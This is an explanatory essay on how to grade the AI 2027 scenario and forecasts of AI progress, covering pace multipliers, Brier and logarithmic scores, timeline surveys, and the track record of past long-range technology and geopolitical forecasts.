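Kokotajlo attributed his move in 2025 to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. According to FutureSearch, the main reason for the reversal in April 2026 was that time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half as Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. The new coding agents also impressed them both. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how capable an AI has to be to automate coding.

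In February, the grade of 65% implied automated coding by mid-2028, even after the adjustment for slower growth. Kokotajlo's own median was later, at 2029. In August he combined three other methods, which extrapolate time horizon, uplift and revenue, and moved the result one month earlier because of the 75% pace. The grading therefore had a small effect on his forecast.

He was encouraged that the methods gave similar dates, but they are not fully independent because the same few people chose the inputs. Those people tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admitted that they might still have favoured their existing views. A reader who compared the charts in the August update told the AI Futures Project that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, now considered 2028 rather than 2027 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

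### Delay or failure

The main objection to a pace multiplier is that it can turn almost any miss into a delay. Any movement in the predicted direction gives a pace above zero, and dividing the scenario's timeline by that pace gives a later date for everything else. At a pace of 10%, AI would fully automate coding in October 2042, and a supporter could still call the scenario right but slow, while someone who had expected AI to level off would say it had failed.

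Prediction markets are stricter about dates. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, people bet play money on separate claims. At one point they gave a 48% chance that AIs would be able to do everything a computer science degree teaches, and a 9% chance that China would nationalise AI research. People who bet on either claim will lose if it doesn't come true until 2027.

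Kokotajlo can answer that the multiplier is a measurement, and that a low one changes his forecast. With a multiplier of 75%, he expects automated coding in mid-2027, and with 60%, in early 2028. His method also includes checking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely" before calculating a pace.

The multiplier also yields testable predictions. If the pace stays at 75%, the world at the end of 2026 should resemble the story's late July 2026. One reader of the February grades predicted that reality would fall further behind every year, because progress in a technology usually slows as it matures. So far the evidence is against him. If 65% was right for the end of 2025 and 75% for mid-August 2026, the pace between those dates was about 87%. This comparison is unreliable because the list of predictions changed, but it shows no sign of a plateau.

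An average that always starts in April 2025 would be slow to reveal a stall. Suppose progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace until August 2026 and then stopped. The multiplier would still be about 0.38 at the end of 2027 and 0.28 at the end of 2028. The 2028 figure would look like slow progress, even though there had been none for more than two years. The team could avoid this by also reporting the pace since the previous grading, which in this case would be zero.

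The multiplier is even less useful for detecting a missing causal link in the scenario. A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is "really two stories", one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap. We can't infer from progress at 75% of the first story's speed that the leap will happen at all, let alone at 75% of the speed predicted for it.

The scenario could go wrong even before the leap, at the step where companies stop needing programmers. The team's preferred method in August extrapolates AI's effect on programmers' speed until they are about 20 or 30 times as fast, then assumes that companies could do without them. A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that speeding up programmers is different from working without any. Someone replied that AI will take over more and more of the work until it does all of it. That may be right, but if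 programmers become 50 times as fast and companies still need them, the scenario is missing a step, and moving its date later would not fix that.

In neither grading does the team give a pace, date or event that would make it abandon the story instead of slowing it down. In February, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed what they would watch in 2026, including uplift studies, revenue, valuations and time horizons. They expected that at the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. When someone asked what evidence would change the April forecast, an AI Futures Project forecaster named faster growth in time horizons, good uplift studies, and coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers. All of these could move the date, but none has a stated level at which the scenario would count as wrong.

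AI 2027 treats a pace up to five times slower than its own as plausible for the events of 2027, so a slowdown could count as failure if progress stays below 20% of the scenario's pace for two years, on measures chosen beforehand. The test for a reversal might be that uplift falls in two successive trials even though the developers have newer models. Falling revenue would be a poor test, because competition can force prices down while AI keeps improving.

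AI 2027 is hardest to grade if AI automates coding and little follows. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after a superhuman coder. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Two years without superintelligence would give Kokotajlo more reason than Lifland to doubt his forecast, since Lifland gave that outcome about a 50% chance. Each could say in advance how long he would wait before deciding his forecast was wrong, for example until the point by which he had given superintelligence a 95% chance of arriving.

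Any such deadline now also needs a rule for counting delays. In August, the team decided that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, although the supplementary material implied that they allowed for other slowdowns. A milestone delayed by a government limit on the size of training runs will no longer count against the forecast. That is fair, but a company may delay a model partly out of caution and partly because it doesn't work well. The team would have to say beforehand how to count such a delay and who decides which reason mattered more.

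## How probability forecasts are scored and how they compare with scenarios

Meteorologists have had a standard way to grade probabilities since 1950, when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a formula for scoring weather forecasts. Scenarios have no such formula, so *AI 2027*'s grade for 2025 depended heavily on how Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged the results.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

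The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. (Brier's original version counts the error for both "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as high.)

Suppose Ada gives an 80% chance that a superhuman coder will exist by March 2027, and Ben gives 20%. If none exists by then, Ada scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Ben scores 0.2² = 0.04.

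The *logarithmic score* uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

logarithmic score = −ln(probability of what happened)

Ada gave a 20% chance that there would be no coder, so she scores 1.61. Ben gave it 80% and scores 0.22. Lower is better here too, but there is no upper limit, and someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite score.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters expect their best score only if they state what they really believe. Take someone who believes an event has a 70% chance. Under the Brier score, she expects 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she plays safe and says 50%, and 0.30 if she says 100% to look bold. More generally, if she believes q and says p, she expects:

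q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the term before it is zero only if p equals q. If the penalty were simply the gap between forecast and outcome, she would do better by exaggerating. If she believed the probability was 70%, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

The logarithmic score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster misstates her belief, her expected score worsens by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her belief and her statement, the same measure that McCaslin and colleagues used to value questions for their conditional trees. Neither rule guarantees honesty in a contest with a single prize, however, because someone unlikely to win with her real beliefs may improve her chances by exaggerating.

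### Why one event settles little

Ben's score is much better than Ada's, but Ada's 80% forecast still left a one-in-five chance of no coder. That result was four times as likely under Ben's forecast as under Ada's, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now lean towards Ben without dismissing Ada.

More questions would soon show which of two people who disagree this strongly is the better forecaster. If they give 80% and 20% to each of ten independent events, and the true probability is 20% each time, Ben, who said 20%, will have the better total score about 97% of the time. Most forecasters disagree by much less. If one says 30% and the other says 40%, and the true probability is 30%, the better forecaster needs about 230 independent questions to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A scenario rarely has that many milestones, and they are seldom independent.

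Rankings based on too few results can reverse quickly. ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind systems were ahead of the superforecasters' median on its preliminary table. By April, three of them had fallen behind as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had a commercial interest in reporting this. The Forecasting Research Institute later counted 17 AI submissions ahead of the superforecasters on the same table, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

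### Calibration and the forecast to beat

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability she gives. Calibration alone doesn't make her forecasts useful. Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. Someone who gives every event 30% is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21, but her forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones. Someone who gives 10% to 50 of the events, of which 5 happen, and 50% to the other 50, of which 25 happen, is just as well calibrated and gets a better score of 0.17.

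Whether 0.17 is good depends on how hard the questions were, so forecasters compare it with the score of a simple *reference forecast*, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue":

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ reference forecast's score)

If the reference forecast is 30% for everything, the second forecaster's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19. A negative result would mean she did worse than the reference forecast. This comparison matters most for rare events. If AI doesn't take over next year, a forecaster who gave takeover a 5% chance will have a Brier score of 0.0025, which looks excellent, but someone who said it was impossible will have a perfect 0.

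Scoring a forecast against a single date can also penalise a near miss heavily. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give the example of an event forecast for 7 July that happens on 14 July. Anyone who thought it likely by the 7th gets a bad score, although most people would say the forecast was close. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for a spread of probabilities over all dates. A judge can then calculate a Brier score for "by 7 July", "by 8 July" and so on, and average the scores. Under this method, a forecast that was a week early scores much better than one that was ten years early.

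### Turning a scenario into probabilities

*Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats scenario analysis as an auxiliary technique, separate from both statistical and judgmental forecasting. It also says that a forecast usually needs a target that people can evaluate unambiguously. Scenario writers can meet this requirement by giving each milestone resolution criteria and a probability. Later milestones need conditional probabilities.

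Consider a short story with three milestones:

1. A superhuman coder exists by the end of 2027.
2. Within a year of that, AI does AI research without human help.
3. Within another year, factories make a million robots a month.

To use invented figures, a believer might give these 30%, 50% and 20%, while a sceptic gives 20%, 10% and 10%. Multiplying along the story gives each person a probability for every point where it could stop.

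| What happens | Believer's probability | Believer's logarithmic score | Sceptic's probability | Sceptic's logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coder by the end of 2027 | 70% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Coder, but no automated research | 15% | 1.90 | 18% | 1.71 |
| Automated research, but no robots | 12% | 2.12 | 1.8% | 4.02 |
| All three | 3% | 3.51 | 0.2% | 6.21 |

A scenario written in the usual way describes only the last row, so readers can't see that the believer gave it a 3% chance. The table also shows that the two hardly differ about the coder and disagree most about whether automated research follows it, which causes the largest change in their relative scores.

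The logarithmic score is convenient because the scores for the separate steps add up to the score for the whole row. In the second row, the believer gets 1.20 for the coder and 0.69 for the missing research step, a total of about 1.90. The sceptic does worse on the coder but slightly better overall.

If no coder exists by the end of 2027, nobody can score the conditional forecasts, and the believer's main claim remains untested. The forecasters can reduce this problem by giving a spread of dates for the coder and keeping the one-year limit for what follows. A coder that arrived in 2030 would worsen the believer's score on timing, but the forecasts would still test whether AI can quickly automate research. A pace multiplier can't separate when the coder arrives from how quickly AI then automates research.

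### How probability forecasts of AI have done

In the survey closest in outlook to *AI 2027*, people made predictions around the start of 2025 about how things would stand at the end of that year. AI Digest ran the survey and analysed the answers with the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Most were fairly new to AI, and half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

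| Measure | Value when asked | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
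| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These enthusiasts overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, as *AI 2027* did, but underestimated them on Cybench and OSWorld. Their biggest mistake was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The companies' combined revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by December. But even from that figure, the doubling or tripling that many participants expected within a year would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most.

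*AI 2027* forecast revenue more accurately than the survey did. OpenAI's revenue was only slightly higher than the scenario predicted for the leading company. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the scenario a few months after the survey, so they had more information and a shorter period to forecast.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of four dangers. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for AI acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, although three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters. The fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

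The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger test in 2022, with 169 experts and superforecasters. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
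|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has one of 0.84, so both look simply wrong. Their logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, are further apart because the experts thought the result almost four times as likely. The logarithmic score is therefore better for questions about takeover, where the difference between 2% and 0.02% matters a lot, but it also lets one surprise outweigh dozens of good forecasts.

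Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and climate technology, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they did not beat two reference forecasts, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These reference forecasts did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend forecast.

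Accuracy on these questions also did not show whom to believe about the long run. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how much risk they saw by 2100. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. A good record over one to three years is a reason to trust someone's next forecast of that length, but so far it has been little help in judging their view of takeover.

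The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, it asked them how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would reach eight hours by about the end of 2026.

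### How the dates have drifted

Sarma and colleagues report that the expected wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI) on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, shrank from about 50 years to about five by 2025. The wait shrank even on questions that also require the AI to have skill with robots. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second date was just over six years away, so the wait had stopped shrinking.

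Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates both earlier and later. According to the title of the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 "After All".

Forecasters should change their forecasts when new evidence appears. Repeated changes in one direction are more suspicious, because forecasters who could see the pattern should already have allowed for it. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The researchers' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people went from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. They may have kept underestimating AI, or they may have been repeatedly surprised by something nobody could have predicted. A judge can't score either explanation until such machines exist.

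### One survey, two dates

The same surveys show that a precise probability can depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and the medians were 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". The medians were also far apart in the newest round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. They were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

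Sarma and colleagues attribute the 56-year gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation partly to the time employers would need to adopt the machines. But neither question is about adoption. AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built* to do it better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. On a literal reading, full automation therefore can't come later than high-level machine intelligence.

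*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that some participants answered the question about tasks and others the one about occupations, so no researcher had to contradict himself to produce this result. In the Istanbul experiment, too, two groups gave averages that could not both be right. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, but perhaps people asked about tasks think of writing or coding, while those asked about occupations think of surgeons and plumbers.

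Forecasts also depend on whether the question asks for a year or a probability. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some AI researchers for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI, and others for the probability that it would exist within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied timelines 57% shorter than the second group's.

| Who answered | Event | Median date |
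|---|---|---|
| AI Digest's 421 participants, around the start of 2025 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | The same | 2042 |
| AI Impacts' researchers, December 2024 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

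Changing the question moved the date by 56 years, compared with 12 years for changing who was asked. The choice of people still matters, and AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less. It invited researchers at 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses.

The 2050 in the last row is the experts' median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their median probability that it does was 80%. Someone who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and would not reach 50% until some years later. The panel's strict definition of AGI requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

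AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the whole range of answers and combining the responses to the two questions. Showing the range is sensible. Combining the responses would give a single date, but it would hide that a small change in wording can move the forecast by half a century.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published 40 scenarios of future emissions in 2000 and deliberately left out probabilities. Its next assessment used the scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that governments needed to know how likely the top of that range was, and would guess if experts did not tell them.

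Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists can estimate how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, but emissions depend on choices people have not made yet, including some they will make because of the scenarios. A single probability could give a false impression of knowledge and make a political decision look like a fact of nature.

Later events support Schneider's worry. Many studies and news reports described RCP8.5, a pathway with very high emissions, as "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it had become increasingly implausible and had never been meant as the most likely outcome. They wanted researchers to say how likely different pathways were. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended using RCP8.5 because its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions. That was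 weak evidence about the rest of the century, since emissions in the different pathways had not yet diverged much.

Conditional probabilities answer part of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection. A scientist can estimate the chance of 3 °C of warming if emissions follow a certain path, without saying how likely governments are to choose that path. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are now similarly conditional, because they assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who wants to know when AI will automate research still has to estimate how likely that assumption is to hold.

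### What each form leaves out

| | Probability forecast | Scenario forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Exact about one event, if the definition is clear | Many dates and details, usually without a stated chance |
| Scoring | Standard formulas, but they need many results | Depends on what the grader counts |
| Causes | Left out, unless the questions are conditional | Explains how one event leads to another |
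| Joint outcomes | Separate figures do not show what happens together | Describes one combination in full |
| Decisions | Helps to weigh a cost against a risk | Shows what people may have to deal with |

The weakness on joint outcomes matters for takeover because takeover requires several things to happen together. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to very fast AI progress and 30% to the leading AIs being misaligned. The chance of both is 9% if the two are independent, but otherwise it could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. Ten milestones that may or may not happen have 1,024 possible combinations, far more than anyone can forecast one by one. A scenario describes one combination that its author thinks deserves attention.

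In a 2020 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the scholars Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts. Planners first write several very different scenarios. For each one, they identify early events that would suggest the world is heading that way and turn them into groups of short-term questions. Forecasters then assign probabilities to the answers and update them over time. Starting from scenarios helps keep the questions from covering only what is easy to measure, and planners can use the forecasters' scores to decide whose probabilities to trust. But the method works only if the early questions are connected to the later outcome, which conditional trees are meant to establish.

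*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which Tetlock also wrote with Karger, Kuusela and others, combines scenarios and probabilities more simply. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, according to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and 14% to rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days. If progress is rapid, they expect the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 59.3%. Anyone can later check how fast AI progressed and, if it was rapid, whether the economists were right about its effects.

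Numbers attached to scenarios can still be misreported. The institute gave its expert panel a similar choice between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but asked what share of panellists would choose each description in 2030. The answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were a probability. It corrected this after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected. Every panellist could expect 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress and still think that rapid progress is very unlikely.

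A good conditional question can also measure how much a milestone would change forecasters' beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress might soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. The figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This was presumably the superforecasters' figure, since the experts started at 20%. Going from 8% to 18% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, so they regarded the milestone as real but limited evidence of such a speed-up.

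Decisions often depend more on the probability of an outcome than on the details of the story. Suppose a retraining programme costs $1 billion and would save $10 billion if AI progress is rapid, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth funding if the chance of rapid progress is above 10%, so the economists' 14% forecast would justify it and a forecast of 5% would not. An official could learn from a scenario why people might need retraining, but not whether the programme is worth funding.

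A single probability is less helpful to officials if their decision could change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance doesn't show officials whether a policy would make it more or less likely. They recommend asking how the forecast changes under different policies. A government considering a limit on the size of training runs would need at least two forecasts of the chance that people lose control of AI, one with the limit and one without it. Only one of them can be scored, because the government will either impose the limit or not.

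## The record of forecasts made decades ahead

A forecast of the probability of AI takeover by 2050 will be scored in 2051, long after governments have decided what to do about the danger. Until then, the best evidence about such forecasts comes from older ones that looked decades ahead and whose target dates have passed.

### Why distant forecasts are hard to score

Weather forecasters can learn from their mistakes every day, but someone who starts making 25-year forecasts at 30 gets her first results at 55. Until then, people relying on her forecasts have to act without knowing whether she is any good. Telling which of two similarly skilled forecasters is better can take hundreds of independent questions, too many to collect by waiting 25 years for each.

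She could ask hundreds of questions at once, but distant events often share causes. If computer chips stop improving, dozens of predictions about technology will fail together. Suppose every pair of n predictions has the same correlation, ρ. For measuring her average accuracy, they are worth only about this many independent predictions:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 predictions and a correlation of 0.2, the answer is about five.

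The forecasts that people remember are also a biased sample. If 1,000 people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right, and people will remember that person's forecasts. "What 2026 Looks Like" may be famous partly because of this effect. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works rely on examples that favor one side, either prescient forecasts or embarrassing ones. Grading a complete list of forecasts published in advance is fairer.

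### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist sometimes called the father of scenario analysis, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade these forecasts from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true scored 1 if they were remarkable and 2 if they were good, while 3 meant "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

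The test was strict. A forecast that seven judges rated 2 and the eighth rated 3 would fail, because its average would be 2.125. The best-rated forecasts included satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. He points to a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or a probability of 83%, so they must have been more confident about the main list. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than the 0.25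 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

On this reading, they were clearly overconfident, but it is harder to say whether 45% is a poor result, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 what they expected from the same list.

The results also varied by subject. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, but no more than about half in any of the other eight fields, which included defence, transport and health. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, and that lower costs kept the trend going by letting more people experiment with them.

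This supports long-range forecasts of computing power, and perhaps of what AI will be able to do. It gives less support to the rest of a takeover scenario, which also needs robots, weapons and governments to develop in particular ways. Someone in 1967 could have correctly predicted that businesses would depend on computers without knowing who would control the computers.

### One forecaster at ten and twenty years

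Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made a forecast closer in form to *AI 2027*. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019, largely by extending trends in computing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he later graded 108 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 89 "entirely correct".

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked volunteers to grade the same forecasts. As *Assessing Kurzweil* explains, he divided them into 172 statements and gave each volunteer the statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would not all skip the same ones. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They judged about half the statements right and half wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for forecasts made ten years ahead.

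Part of the gap between 82% and about half may come from how each man counted predictions. A commenter on Armstrong's results pointed out that Armstrong and Kurzweil split the text differently. If a passage makes three claims and two come true, one grader could record one essentially correct prediction, while another could record two correct predictions and one wrong one.

Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), he reported considerably worse results, with more than half of the statements strongly wrong. He had wondered whether a longer period would give trends time to outweigh short-term noise or give more things time to go wrong, and the second seems to have happened with Kurzweil's predictions.

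The comparison is useful because the author, the book and the method of grading were the same, and only the lead time was meant to differ. But Kurzweil may also have made bolder claims about 2019, and some of them may yet come true. His record is still a reason not to treat a good grade for *AI 2027*'s first two years as support for its account of 2030.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. Many of the predicted dates had passed by 2012.

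People have long predicted that human-level AI is about 20 years away, and the failure of past predictions does not show that the same prediction is wrong today. If human-level AI arrives in 2032, someone who said in 2010 that it was 22 years away will have been right, but may have had no better reasons than someone who said the same in 1970.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) also became known for finding that AI experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of other people. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a popular reason for ignoring the experts, though it doesn't show that their predictions were better.

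All 95 predictions concern only when AI will reach human level. Armstrong and Sotala treat claims about the consequences as a separate, conditional kind of prediction. Their example is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Nobody can grade such a claim until its condition is met, and most claims about takeover are also conditional.

### Whether old forecasts can settle the matter

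Open Philanthropy, a foundation, wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser, who worked there, looked for past studies of such forecasts and commissioned a new one, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to check at least 400 forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of these studies, partly because so many forecasts were vague.

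| Forecast | Year made | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air reaches 380 parts per million by 2000 | 1972 | Yes (it was about 370, so the forecast was too high) |
| 400 cities have passed a million people in 2000 | 1980 | Only roughly, because sources lack figures for 2000 and "city" is ambiguous |
| A central data store has "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 | 1964 | No, because this could mean thousands of users or billions |
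| "Reliable" weather forecasts are in use between 1972 and 1988 | 1964 | No, because it sets no level of accuracy |

Precise wording solves only one of the problems Muehlhauser found. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a judge can't tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident. There was usually no simple forecast to compare theirs with. They also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check. As far as he could tell, even the organisers and funders of the most prominent studies never checked the results.

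A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* objects that some distant events are easy to predict and others are hopeless, so researchers should start with the easiest cases and see how far accuracy extends. This seems right, since a demographer can say a lot about how many 40-year-olds there will be in 2050 but almost nothing about who will govern them. Muehlhauser's findings support neither optimism nor pessimism about long-range forecasting, because the record is too vague to show whether it works.

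### Nuclear weapons and borders 25 years on

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence against Philip Tetlock's earlier claim that nobody could predict geopolitics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In 1988 Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments later identified the first superforecasters, asked 13 forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question and added 40 questions on whether borders would change. The paper scores both sets of answers, the last of which came due in 2022.

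| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: reference forecast | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: reference forecast | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

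The reference forecast assigns every country a probability equal to the rate at which change actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' skill relative to this forecast was 1 − 0.05/0.10, or about 0.5. For forecasts about borders, the figure was only about 0.12, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

On average, the nuclear specialists gave higher chances than the other forecasters to the countries that did declare nuclear weapons within 25 years (72% versus 52%) and lower chances to those that didn't (9% versus 13%). Both groups made these judgments quickly, at about one country a minute.

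But the result depends on three events, the first nuclear weapons tests of the period by India and Pakistan, within weeks of each other in 1998, and by North Korea in 2006. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that forecasters had a chance of predicting, since nuclear status and borders change slowly and for known reasons. They accept that a sceptic could call the questions easy and the period calm.

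The study suggests that whether a country will build nuclear weapons may be easier to predict than whether its borders will change, because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. A takeover scenario raises both kinds of question. Whether a company can build enough data centres by 2030 is like the question about weapons, and whether a government would then let AI run its army is like the question about borders. The study gives some reason to listen to specialists about data centres, but no reason to listen to them about governments.

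### Why short-range skill may not last

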